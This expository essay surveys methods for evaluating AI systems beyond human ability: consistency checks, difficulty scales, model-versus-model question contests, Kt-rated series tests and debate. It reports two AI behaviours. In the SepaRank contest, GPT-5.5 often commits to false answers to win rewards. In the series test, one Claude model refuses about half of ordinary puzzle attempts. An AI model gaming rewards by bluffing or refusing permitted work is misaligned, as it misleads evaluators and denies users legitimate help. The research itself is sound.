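Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs via Deep Learning*, trained neural networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. One task was to infer each patient's sex, which eye specialists did not know how to do from such a photograph. The researchers could still check the answers easily because the patients' data included their sex. Given photographs of one man and one woman picked at random, the network could tell which was the man's 97 per cent of the time.

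The specialists were in the same position as the examiner with the red and green cards until the network's success showed that there was a difference to look for. In *Predicting Sex from Retinal Fundus Photographs Using Automated Deep Learning*, Korot and colleagues (2021) trained a similar network, which identified the sex correctly in 86.5 per cent of photographs from the collection it had learned from and 78.6 per cent of photographs from an eye hospital. Among the hospital photographs, it was correct for 85.4 per cent of healthy eyes but only 69.4 per cent of eyes with disease affecting the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina. At least part of the difference between the sexes is therefore likely to be in the fovea.

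The drop at the hospital is also a reminder that the network could be relying on something other than the eye, such as a habit of the clinic that took the picture, even when its answers match the record. Testing it on photographs from elsewhere reduces this risk. The evaluator must also trust the record, and somebody must have had another way to get the answer.

Evaluators normally check forecasts by waiting for the outcome. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, compared Google DeepMind's hurricane model with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center for the storms of 2026 up to 6 September. The model predicted the storms' paths better, by as much as 30 per cent five days ahead, and predicted their strength about as well. An evaluator can measure how far a storm passed from its predicted path without understanding how the model made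 the prediction. But each season has a limited number of storms, and a model may do better in one year than in the next.

An evaluator needs many outcomes to judge probability forecasts. If a system gives rain a 70 per cent chance and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been good. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a forecaster has to score below 0.25 to show any skill.

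Some outcomes are never observed. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a system that predicts whether a suspect will commit another crime. If the court keeps the suspect in jail, nobody learns whether the prediction was right. The evaluator can then score the system only on suspects whom the court released, and they may differ from the jailed suspects in ways that matter to the prediction. Other outcomes are observed too late. A forecast for 2040 may matter to a decision now, but the evaluator cannot score it for over a decade.

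### Using experts who can only say what is wrong

Even when nobody knows the right answer, people may know that some answers are wrong. A heart specialist who cannot diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem is not in the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such partial knowledge.

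Suppose each question has K possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. For every question, the evaluator picks one of the K specialists at random and asks only whether the correct answer is in their field. If the specialist says yes, which happens for one question in K on average, the evaluator knows the correct answer. If the specialist says no, the evaluator can rule out one option, and because the evaluator chose the specialist at random, every wrong option was equally likely to be ruled out.

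The evaluator then counts how often the system chose the option that the specialist ruled out. Call this rate q, and call the system's unknown accuracy A. When the system is right, it never chooses the ruled-out option. When it is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − A, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the specialist has ruled out that same option with probability 1/(K − 1). So

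q = (1 − A) / (K − 1), and therefore A = 1 − (K − 1)q.

With five options and a q of 4 per cent, the accuracy is 1 − 4 × 0.04, or 84 per cent. If a system gets 160 of 1,000 questions wrong, the evaluator will catch about 40 of the errors and can multiply that count by four to estimate the total, without knowing which other answers are wrong.

This estimate is less precise than one from full answers, because the evaluator multiplies a small count, on which chance has a larger effect. Yin and colleagues show that replacing one full answer takes 1 + (K − 2)/A rule-outs, or about 4.6 in the example. With 1,000 rule-outs, the estimate of 84 per cent has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for 1,000 full answers. The number of rule-outs needed rises steeply when there are many options and the system is weak. With sixteen options and an accuracy of 20 per cent, it is 71.

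Yin and colleagues tried the formula on benchmarks whose answers they knew. On questions from American medical licensing exams, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, scored 92.7 per cent against the full answer key. Three estimates, each from 300 rule-outs, also averaged 92.7 per cent. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with up to ten options per question, the three estimates averaged 77 per cent, close to the 78 per cent from the full key, but their standard deviation was more than 12 points. When some full answers are available, combining them with the rule-outs gives a steadier result than either alone.

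No specialists took part in these experiments. Yin and colleagues generated the rule-outs from the answer keys, so every rule-out was correct and each wrong option was equally likely to be ruled out. Real specialists would sometimes rule out the right answer, and the formula magnifies such mistakes. If 1 per cent of the rule-outs in the example were false, q would rise from 4 to 4.8 per cent and the estimated accuracy would fall from 84 to about 81 per cent. Ruling out some wrong options more often than others can distort the estimate more. If a hospital let specialists pick which cases to comment on, and they mostly ruled out diagnoses that no one would seriously consider, the system would rarely have chosen those diagnoses. q might then drop to 1 per cent, and the formula would give an accuracy of 96 per cent.

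The method also requires the list of options to include the right one. Each specialist can recognise only one option, so every option needs its own specialist. If the patient has a disease that medicine has not yet described, every specialist will rule out their own field, and there will be no correct option to score.

### Marking against people who make mistakes

Often the only answer key is a set of human opinions known to contain errors. Researchers usually combine several people's answers, for instance by majority vote, and treat the result as the truth. Xu and colleagues studied how to use such a key to evaluate a system that may be better than the people who supplied the answers. They found an upper bound on the average person's accuracy and a lower bound on the system's, neither of which requires the true answers.

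How often human annotators agree sets an upper bound on their accuracy. Suppose two annotators are each right with probability a, and one being right does not make the other less likely to be right. Then both are right at least a² of the time. They agree whenever both are right, so a² cannot exceed their rate of agreement. If they agree on 81 per cent of the questions, each can be right at most 90 per cent of the time, because 0.9² is 0.81.

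The rate at which the system agrees with the majority human answer is a lower bound on its accuracy. This assumes that, on questions the majority gets wrong, the system gives the right answer at least as often as it gives the majority's wrong one. For example, if the majority is right on 90 of 100 questions, the system might agree with it on 85 of those and on 4 of the other 10, for 89 agreements. Under the assumption, the system is also right on at least 4 of those 10, and so on at least 89 questions overall.

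If the lower bound on the system's accuracy is above the upper bound on people's, the system is better than the average annotator. Xu and colleagues applied this to SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the task is to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They estimated that the average annotator could be right at most 88 per cent of the time, or 90 per cent by a more cautious estimate. A language model called SemBERT agreed with the combined human answer on 92 per cent of pairs. On another task, sorting film reviews into five grades of approval, the best model reached 59 per cent and the upper bound for people was 66, so the comparison could not show which was better.

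Even a perfect system would agree with the majority only where the majority is right. If the majority is right 92 per cent of the time, the lower bound on that system's accuracy cannot exceed 92 per cent. So the method can show that a system is more accurate than the average annotator, but not that it is far more accurate than the majority.

The assumption about mistakes matters most in the cases where an evaluator would want this method. Xu and colleagues could check it on their generated images because they had the true answers. When the combined human answer to a question about shapes was wrong, their weaker model was still right 58 per cent of the time. But a system trained on people's labels may have learned their errors too. If no doctor can see a certain tumour, the majority will call the scan clear, a system that imitates doctors will agree, and that agreement will overstate the system's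 accuracy. Xu and colleagues recommend testing for this by getting true answers to a few of the questions.

### Looking for contradictions

An evaluator without an answer key may know how the right answers to different questions must relate to one another. For example, a team's chance of surviving the group stage of the next World Cup must be at least as high as its chance of winning the tournament, even though nobody yet knows whether it will win. Fluri and colleagues turned this idea into a general test. They find questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, ask the system each question separately, and check whether its answers are related in that way.

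A violation proves that at least one of the answers is wrong, though not which one. People can follow this short proof of error without being able to do the task, and critiques in a debate aim to provide the same kind of proof. Violations can also give an upper bound on accuracy. If a system answers 100 separate pairs of yes-or-no questions and contradicts itself on 10 pairs, it has made at least 10 mistakes in 200 answers, so it was right at most 95 per cent of the time. The bound applies only to the system as tested, since better elicitation might remove the contradictions.

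Fluri and colleagues tried the test on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that was already far better than people. It rates a position from −1, a certain loss, to 1, a certain win. A beginner cannot say what the right rating is but can see that certain positions must have the same one. The rating should stay the same if the two sides swap pieces and turns, or if a board without pawns is rotated when castling is no longer possible. It should also stay the same after a player makes the only legal move or, apart from a small adjustment, the move that the program itself recommends.

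Leela nearly always passed. When the sides were swapped in 400,000 positions, the two ratings differed by more than 0.05 in only 0.4 per cent of them. They differed by that much in 20 per cent of 200,000 artificial positions without pawns, but by more than 0.5 in fewer than one in a thousand. Some failures were severe. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at zero, because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

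Random sampling is a poor way to find such contradictions. When Fluri and colleagues used an algorithm that repeatedly altered positions to make the contradictions larger, the share with a difference above 0.75 rose from 0.01 to 0.09 per cent. An evaluator who finds no contradictions may therefore not have looked hard enough. Giving Leela eight times as much search cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. The contradictions an evaluator does find also don't mark the program's ceiling, since Leela could misjudge these positions and still beat any human player.

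Language models were much less consistent. Fluri and colleagues wrote 380 questions about the future in 1,220 variants and put them to two OpenAI models. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong. For an event and its opposite, a violation is strong if the two probabilities add up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2.

| Relation between the questions | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
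|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| The same question in other words | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| A quantity that can only rise, or only fall, over the years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Two events, each alone and given the other | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Chance variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the test with reworded questions. GPT-4 improved greatly on the simpler relations but hardly at all on the relation between conditional probabilities, so harder checks may still find errors when easier ones no longer do.

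Legal decisions showed similar failures, but fewer of them. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 real suspects, and then to versions of the same suspects with a better or worse criminal record. In 78 cases, the model refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record. Hardly anyone would defend that pattern, even if they disagree about who deserves bail.

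These results date from 2023, and later work asked whether consistency also says something about accuracy. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured contradictions by the profit they offer to a gambler. If a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60 per cent chance of winning, a gambler can sell it a ticket on each for 60 cents. Only one ticket can pay out a dollar, so the gambler keeps at least 20 cents whoever wins. (Their actual measure uses a more elaborate betting rule, under which contradictions between probabilities close to 0 or 1 cost more.)

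Paleka and colleagues compared how badly forecasters violated each consistency check with their Brier scores on questions whose outcomes were known. One check requires the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B given A, to equal the chance that both happen. Larger violations of this check correlated with worse forecasting, at 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the check that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 1, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the forecasters who contradicted themselves more were, if anything, slightly better. The researchers caution that they tested few forecasters and that better models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent. The correlations are some reason to use the best of these checks to compare forecasters before outcomes are known, but not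 to estimate how accurate a forecaster is.

A system can also be completely consistent and still wrong. A program that rated every chess position as a draw would pass all of Fluri and colleagues' chess checks. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50 per cent to everything passes several of theirs. Such answers are easy to spot, but other consistent errors are harder to detect. A system that dated every event ten years too late would never contradict itself about the order of events or the number of years between them. An evaluator who knew no dates could question it indefinitely without finding an error, but a single correct date would reveal the problem.

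Consistency becomes a worse guide to accuracy once somebody tries to improve it. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites several studies in which training made language models' probabilities more coherent. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove certain contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent on those checks, but they did not reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate. Earlier, when Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations on the check comparing those two answers fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but strong violations on reworded questions rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent.

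*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the newer models it covers score very well on consistency checks when the related outcomes belong to a single event, such as bitcoin ending the year above $200,000 or above $220,000. Contradictions still appear when related questions are asked separately. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports them in GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, even with a news search. Yuan and colleagues then compared several ways of repairing the forecasts. When they asked a language model without special training to reconcile them, it removed every contradiction they measured but made the Brier score 4 per cent worse. Their own method, which trained a small model to compare the reasoning behind the forecasts as well as the numbers, left between a tenth and a fifth of the inconsistency but improved the Brier score by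 9 per cent. Without the reasoning, the improvement was less than 3 per cent. An evaluator with only the consistency scores would have preferred the worse forecasts, and Yuan and colleagues could tell which were better only because they knew the outcomes.

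## How can a limit be placed on a scale when nobody knows how hard the tasks are?

A score of 620 out of 1,000 from an answer key or a machine check doesn't show where a system's competence ends, because the 380 mistakes might all be on the hardest questions or be scattered among easy ones. To find the limit, the evaluator has to rank the questions by difficulty, and if the limit is above human level, the ranking has to include questions that nobody has answered yet.

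### Scales fitted to test scores

The usual method is to infer difficulty from the scores, so that a question most examinees get wrong counts as hard. The research organisation Epoch AI rates whole benchmarks this way in its Epoch Capabilities Index. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model counts as capable if it scores well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models score badly on it. Because each definition depends on the other, ability and difficulty are estimated together, much as one solves simultaneous equations. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes fitting the logistic formula, with a slope for each benchmark, by finding the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the scores. The fit uses no other information, such as a model's age or the computing power used to train it.

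For example, WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 on this scale. Their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, so a model with an ability of 150 should score about 59 per cent on WeirdML and 72 per cent on ARC-AGI.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Ho and colleagues, whose method the index was developed from, point out that adding the same number to every ability and difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores. Stretching the scale doesn't change them either, provided the slopes shrink to match. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model at 170 is then as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Epoch AI calls a value on its own "an abstract number", and one has to go back to the benchmarks to learn what a model at 170 can do.

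That does not help with a benchmark that every model fails. Suppose the best model has an ability of 160 and a new benchmark has the same slope as ARC-AGI. The formula predicts a score of about 0.2 per cent if the benchmark's difficulty is 190, and 0.0003 per cent if it is 220. In both cases the model would most likely score zero on a hundred questions, so the result cannot distinguish a difficulty of 190 from one of 220, or even 500. Ho and colleagues had a milder form of this problem. Few models had done well on their newest benchmarks, so the estimated difficulties of those benchmarks were the most uncertain and probably too high.

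A score of zero may also have nothing to do with difficulty. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026), a study of tasks that AI systems carry out by typing commands, notes that a leaderboard can show that no system has passed a task but not why. The instructions may leave something out, or the program that checks the solution may be faulty.

Scales based on people reach a limit in the same way. Canary Institute's *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* rates AI systems by how few people can match them in mathematics competitions. An American contestant gets a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad about once every two years. That makes a perfect score a one-in-8-million achievement, equivalent to an IQ of 177 on the usual bell curve. AI systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu got perfect scores in July 2026. This places them at 177 or above, but no harder contest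 has enough human winners to determine how far above.

### What chess ratings leave out

Chess players have used a scale without tasks for decades. In the Elo system, every player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings gives the score that each player should expect against the other, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

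This is the logistic curve again, with an opponent in place of a task. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64 per cent, and one rated 400 points above should score 91 per cent. After each game, a player's rating changes by a fixed number, say 20, multiplied by the difference between the actual and expected scores. Beating an equal opponent adds 10 points, and beating one rated 400 points higher adds about 18.

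Nobody has to judge the moves, so a stronger program extends the scale by winning. But the ratings don't show how close any program is to perfect play. If every program misjudged the same kind of endgame in the same way, none would exploit the others' mistakes, and their ratings could be the same as if they all understood it.

Ho and colleagues mention that chess puzzles can have ratings too. Each attempt can count as a game, in which the puzzle gains points if the player fails to solve it. A puzzle that nobody solves keeps gaining points, in ever smaller steps, and its rating never settles. The rating therefore depends on how many players have tried the puzzle rather than on how hard it is, and the same is true of a benchmark on which every model scores zero.

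### Models that set questions for one another

Most tasks have no rule that decides the winner. *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* (Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models compete by writing questions for one another, so that the questions can become harder as the models improve.

The simplest such contest is a duel in which each model tries to set a question that its opponent cannot answer. Han and colleagues object that this duel is too easy to win. A model could ask "What number am I thinking of?", or multiply two large primes and ask for the factors. Beating a rival with the factoring problem shows only that the contestant can multiply, though knowing the answer in advance is an advantage when an evaluator sets the problem.

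In their protocol, SepaRank, one model writes a yes-or-no question and commits to an answer. Several other models, the solvers, see the question but not the answer. Each reports a probability that the committed answer is "yes". The model that wrote the question then earns

reward = 4 × the average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

where pᵢ is the probability reported by solver i and p̄ is the average over all solvers. The average of the squared differences is the variance, and the 4 makes the highest possible reward 1. Suppose three of five solvers report 0.9 and the other two report 0.1. The average is 0.58, the variance is about 0.154, and the reward is 0.61. If all five report the same probability, the reward is zero, whether the question was too easy or too hard.

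The solvers lose points according to the Brier score, with the committed answer counting as the outcome, so a solver with no idea does best to report 0.5 and lose 0.25. This guards against questions that rely on private information. Sensible solvers will all answer 0.5 when asked whether the number somebody is thinking of is odd, so the question earns nothing. The same goes for a question about the factors of a huge number.

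A model could still earn steady rewards with questions that separate very weak solvers from the rest. To discourage this, the protocol gradually makes models with good results more likely to serve as solvers. Writers then have to find questions on which strong models disagree. All models can see the earlier rounds, and every model takes a turn at writing. A model's final score combines its rewards as a writer with its losses as a solver, each measured against the other models.

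Han and colleagues ran ten games of twenty rounds with 11 models and panels of five solvers. They gave the models no tools and, to save money, set them to reason as little as possible. In one version each question was a short program that returns 0 or 1, and in the other it was an ordinary question in English. One program by GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, relied on a quirk of the programming language Python. The special value "not a number" does not equal itself, but a list that contains it does, because Python first checks whether the items are the same object when it compares lists. Only some solvers got this right.

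GPT-5.5 came first in the version with programs, followed by GPT-5.4, and GPT-4o-mini, an old small model, came last. With questions in English, the top two were statistically indistinguishable, but the ranking as a whole hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between the two versions (1 would mean an identical order). The scores also correlated at 0.94 with the models' average results on ordinary benchmarks, and at 0.90 with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects. High correlations are not surprising with only 11 models, one of them much weaker than the best. The correlations were also measured in a range where ordinary benchmarks still work, while the protocol is meant for the range where those benchmarks don't.

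### What the contest rewards

A writer may commit to a false answer. In the version with programs, 87 per cent of commitments matched what the program returns, but false ones earned 2.4 times as much because they divided solvers who worked out the program's result from solvers who expected a trick. GPT-5.5 committed to a false answer 41 per cent of the time, more than any other model. Claude Opus 4.8 was honest 97.5 per cent of the time and put explanatory comments in 92 per cent of its programs, so solvers tended to agree and it earned little as a writer. It finished fifth overall, despite having the third-best record as a solver.

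Solvers responded by studying the writers. After one model had asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to "no", Qwen3.7-Max answered 0.5 to that model's later questions, which limited the loss to 0.25 whatever the writer did. This strategy is sound, but an evaluator trying to measure arithmetic would have learned about bluffing instead. When the question is a program, having another program run it would expose a false commitment. No comparable check exists for open questions, which the protocol was supposed to make testable.

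The safeguard against private information also depends on good solvers. GPT-4o-mini favoured the wrong answer 40 per cent of the time and remained confident, so its average loss was 0.388, worse than if it had answered 0.5 to everything. An overconfident solver can create disagreement even about private information, such as what number someone is thinking of. A model can also copy an earlier question that divided the solvers, so repeats in the English version rose from 3 per cent of questions in the first five rounds to 20 per cent in the last five.

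A more basic difficulty is that the strongest model scores nothing for writing a question that it alone can answer. Well-calibrated solvers will all report 0.5, just as they would if it had asked about a number it had chosen in secret, so the protocol does not distinguish a question that only the writer can work out from one that depends on the writer's private knowledge. The strongest model can still show its lead as a solver, but only if a weaker model writes a question hard enough to reveal it. If only one solver in five knows the answer and reports 1 while the others report 0.5, the writer scores 0.16. An easier question that split the panel would score several times as much, so the writers have little incentive to look for the point at which the strongest model fails.

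A mistake that all the models share also goes undetected. If the model that writes a question commits to a wrong answer and the solvers all give the same one, they all score well. Critique-resilient benchmarking, which also ranks models by their own questions, tries to catch such errors by having a judge settle disputes, but the judge can catch an error only if the models disagree about it.

### Fixing the difficulty in advance

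An evaluator who wants to know where a model's competence ends needs tasks whose difficulty doesn't depend on who has solved them. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, builds such tasks from hidden rules. The examinee sees the beginning of a series and must find the rule in order to continue it, while whoever made up the rule can work out the next terms just by following it.

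The measure of difficulty comes from Leonid Levin, a computer scientist who studied the cost of searching for programs in the 1970s. For a given piece of data x, Levin's Kt is

Kt(x) = the smallest value of ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p)

over all programs p that produce x. Here ℓ(p) is the length of the program in bits and t(p) is the number of steps it takes to run. (The base-2 logarithm of 8 is 3, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.) A series has a low Kt if some short program produces it quickly.

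This sum tracks how much computing time it takes to find the program by search. A computer can run all possible programs side by side, giving each program of length ℓ a share of 1/2^ℓ of its time. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 of the time, so if it needs 8 steps, it will finish by the time the computer has done 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 steps in all. The base-2 logarithm of 8,192 is 13, which is the program's length (10) plus the logarithm of its running time (3). Each additional bit of Kt doubles the number of steps. Levin showed that no general method of searching for a checkable solution is faster by more than a constant factor, although that factor can be enormous.

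In 1998, Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado built a test called the C-test from this idea, using series of letters and a very simple imaginary computer. They required every series to have only one reasonable continuation, which rules out many ordinary puzzles. For example, a, b, b, c, c might continue with c if the rule is one a, two b's, three c's, or with d if the rule is one a and then each later letter twice. Both rules are about equally short, so the test could not use this series.

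On such a simple computer, a rule that mentions the months of the year is very long, because the program has to spell out every month. The new test therefore replaces the simple computer with a language model, which has already learned the months, and the program with a description in plain words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a less likely token takes more bits. A token with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10. The length of a description is the total number of bits for its tokens. The number of tokens the model writes before it reaches the answer replaces the running time.

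The model measures the information in a description after seeing the start of the series, so only what the series doesn't already suggest counts. If the model can continue 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 without help, the description is empty and adds no information. The difficulty of a series is the least information a hint must add for a particular small model to continue it, plus a small amount for the time it takes.

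### From a rule to a test question

Hernández-Orallo's main reference model is Qwen3-14B, small enough to run on one modest graphics processor. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast commercial model, does most of the other work. The procedure has five steps.

1. Gemini invents a rule around a theme such as chess openings or snooker.
2. Gemini runs the rule several times without seeing the earlier results. The series goes forward only if the runs agree.
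3. Gemini looks for rival rules that give the same beginning and then diverge. If a rival costs about as little as the cheapest statement of the true rule, more terms have to be shown. A series that still has a cheap rival at the greatest length tried drops out.
4. Qwen3-14B sees the beginning together with various hints and tries to write up to 20 further terms. The cheapest hint that works sets the difficulty. If nothing works, not even the full rule, the series drops out.
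5. The examinees see only the beginning and have to give the next five terms. All five must be right.

One series in the test begins yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5. Each term is the name of a month written backwards, cut to its first three letters and followed by the month's number. January and February both give "yra", and the next term, for June, is enu6.

The shortest statement of the whole rule takes 128.3 bits. Another rule counts as a serious rival only if it takes at most 20.6 bits more, which is about the length of an exception added to a rule. The shortest rival, which lists the five terms and then repeats a constant, takes 159.5 bits. That is 31.2 bits more, so no rival qualifies and five terms are enough.

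Without a hint, Qwen3-14B treated the letters as numbers and found nothing. The hint "nth month" takes 38.4 bits, and with it the model got through only four of the 20 terms. The hint "Month names reversed" takes 39.5 bits, and with it the model wrote all 20 terms in 1,792 tokens. The base-2 logarithm of 1,792 is 10.8, so the difficulty is 39.5 + 10.8 = 50.3 bits. The hint doesn't mention the three letters or the number because anyone can see those in the series.

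Twelve models then tried the series three times each, and 21 of the 36 attempts were right. The most common mistake was to start again with yra6, yra7, hcr8. Hernández-Orallo goes through three other series in the same detail.

| The series begins | Cheapest description that worked | Difficulty in bits | Right answers in 36 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday | "5 basic tastes" | 41.8 | 14 |
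| yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5 | "Month names reversed" | 50.3 | 21 |
| h pct fat, he pct fat, li pct fat, be pct fat | The full rule, written as a program | 200.7 | 6 |
| red 1, yellow 9, green 21, brown 71 | The full rule, in words | 302.9 | 0 |

The last of these lists the snooker balls in order of value and gives each a number. For the fourth term, one multiplies 4 by the value of the brown ball, also 4, squares the result to get 256, adds the digits to get 13, adds 4, and reverses 17 to get 71. If the result were even, one would then halve it. Given 60 terms, nearly all the examinees got the colours right, but none got the numbers right.

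### Where twelve models stopped

Gemini produced 151 series. Of these, 107 gave the same terms when Gemini ran the rule again, 71 had no simple alternative rule, and Qwen3-14B continued 51 when given at least one description. On those 51, the rank correlation between difficulty and the models' success was −0.79 (95 per cent interval −0.87 to −0.67), where −1 would mean success always falls as difficulty rises.

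The strongest examinee was GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model. Its fitted response curve stays above two thirds up to 129 bits, crosses one half at about 160, which is the model's ceiling, and falls below one third at 190. The hardest series has a difficulty of 380 bits, which leaves 190 bits above the one-third point for measuring stronger models. All of these difficulties were measured with Qwen3-14B, a far weaker model.

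The number 160 is uncertain because only ten series lie above 190 bits. GPT-5.6-sol got 27 per cent of its attempts at them right and solved two of the ten in most attempts. With so few series, its true rate there could be anywhere from 3 to 56 per cent, which includes rates well above one third. All six of the strongest models failed on the same seven of the ten, which suggests that series above 190 bits are hard.

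Some failures were refusals to answer. Claude Fable 5.1 refused in 100 of its 213 attempts at the 71 series without rivals. Hernández-Orallo guesses that the cryptic text triggered its safety filters because it looked like an attempt to trick the model. In the published comparison, another model answers whenever Fable refuses. Such substitutes wrote roughly two fifths of the replies, so the curve labelled "Fable" combines results from more than one model. The three Anthropic models that refused did so mostly on hard series. The series with at least one refusal had a median difficulty of 176 bits, compared with 45 for the rest. If an evaluator counted refusals as wrong answers, the curve would therefore fall at about the right difficulty, but because of refusals rather than failures to find the rule.

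### How much the bits mean

Different reference models give the same series different difficulties. The months series has a difficulty of 50.3 bits with Qwen3-14B, 113.5 with the smaller Qwen3-8B and 127.7 with Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, because the last two needed the whole rule. The measured abilities of the twelve examinees change much less. Their order is nearly the same with all three, and abilities measured with Qwen3-8B are about 1.46 times those measured with Qwen3-14B. Switching between these two models is like changing the unit of measurement while keeping the same zero, whereas Epoch AI's index has no fixed zero.

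But the choice of reference model also limits how far the scale reaches. Qwen3-8B could handle only 32 series, and the hardest had a difficulty of 190 bits. On its scale, GPT-5.6-sol's curve would not drop below one third until 283 bits, and there are no series that difficult to test it on. The evaluator's own limit therefore still applies in a milder form, because the small model has to be able to follow a rule even though it doesn't have to find it. A series whose rule is too laborious for the small model is left out of the test.

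The link between bits and search is looser than the theory suggests. Finding a 160-bit rule by blind search would take about 2^160 steps, far more than any computer could perform. GPT-5.6-sol had at most 16,000 tokens, or about 2^14. It evidently recognises parts of a rule that Qwen3-14B would need to be given, so it has to search for far fewer than 160 bits. The bits rank the tasks but don't measure the examinee's work.

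The running time also adds little so far. Without it, the correlation with success is −0.78 instead of −0.79. Even the number of characters in Gemini's original rule has a correlation of −0.68. The full measure has a clearer advantage over rule length for the harder half of the series and the six strongest models, where a scale is most needed. There its correlation is −0.48, compared with −0.31 for rule length.

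The more serious problem is that nobody can be sure of having found the cheapest description. The months series shows this on a small scale. "Months reversed" would have cost slightly less than the winning hint and might well have worked, but the program never tried it. The series about milk fat shows how large the error can be. Its rule starts with the numbers 1 and 3, repeatedly prints the chemical element whose atomic number is the smaller of the two, and doubles that number, starting again from the bottom when it passes 118. After a while the terms repeat in blocks of eight, each block appearing twice. The examinees saw enough terms to notice this, and could have copied the next five without knowing anything about doubling. (GPT-5.6-sol didn't notice. It found the doubling but missed that there were two numbers, and failed all three times.)

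The stated difficulty is therefore an upper bound. A task labelled 200 bits may be much easier for an examinee that finds a shortcut, and solving it is then weaker evidence of competence than solving a task that is really that hard. The error is likely to grow as examinees become more capable relative to the small model, because they will find more shortcuts that it misses.

The test covers only series, written in English and drawn mostly from Western culture, so a high score is little evidence that a system can, for example, find tumours that no doctor sees. Among present models, however, the ability to continue such series does correlate with general performance. Hernández-Orallo compared the abilities from the test with Epoch AI's index for the ten models that appear in both, and found a rank correlation of 0.76. It is unknown whether this correlation will hold for stronger models, and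 developers could weaken it by training models on series of this kind.

### The same mistake on both scales

GPT-5.6-sol and two of the strongest Claude models each continued the snooker series at least once with blue 27, pink 37, black 9, red 57, yellow 77. The right answer was blue 4, pink 49, black 9, red 19, yellow 9. The evaluator could mark all three wrong because it had generated the series from a rule.

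In a contest like that of Han and colleagues, a model might ask whether the next term is blue 27. If the solvers were all confident that it is, the model that wrote the question would earn nothing, even if it knew better and had committed to "no". The solvers would all lose the same number of points, so their ranking would not change. A contest finds differences between models, so it would miss an error that all the solvers share.

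The contest covers a wider range of questions. It can include any question that divides the models, on medicine or law as well as number series, and it gains harder questions as new models join. That may be all an evaluator needs to choose the best of several systems, but the contest cannot support a claim that the best one is too weak to do something dangerous.

An evaluator can use a constructed scale to place a limit, at least for the kind of task the scale contains, though the scale may turn out to be wrong. No model has yet solved the series at the top of Hernández-Orallo's scale, but if the scale is sound, stronger models should generally solve those near 200 bits before those near 380. If they solve them in no particular order, the labels at the top measure something other than difficulty, and the evaluator can discover this without understanding any of the solutions.

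## Can a judge who cannot see the task learn the truth from a debate?

A difficulty scale is little use to an evaluator who cannot tell which answers are right, and many tasks have no answer key, automated test or later outcome to check them against. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that two AI systems argue over the answer in front of a person, who judges the argument instead of the task.

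### How a long dispute shrinks to one point

Both debaters see the question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this claim as a hypothesis, and most later experiments try to test it.

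In one of their examples, the judge is deciding where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. A full comparison would branch into beaches, prices and average temperatures, but the debate follows a single branch because each debater attacks the point that matters most to the other's case.

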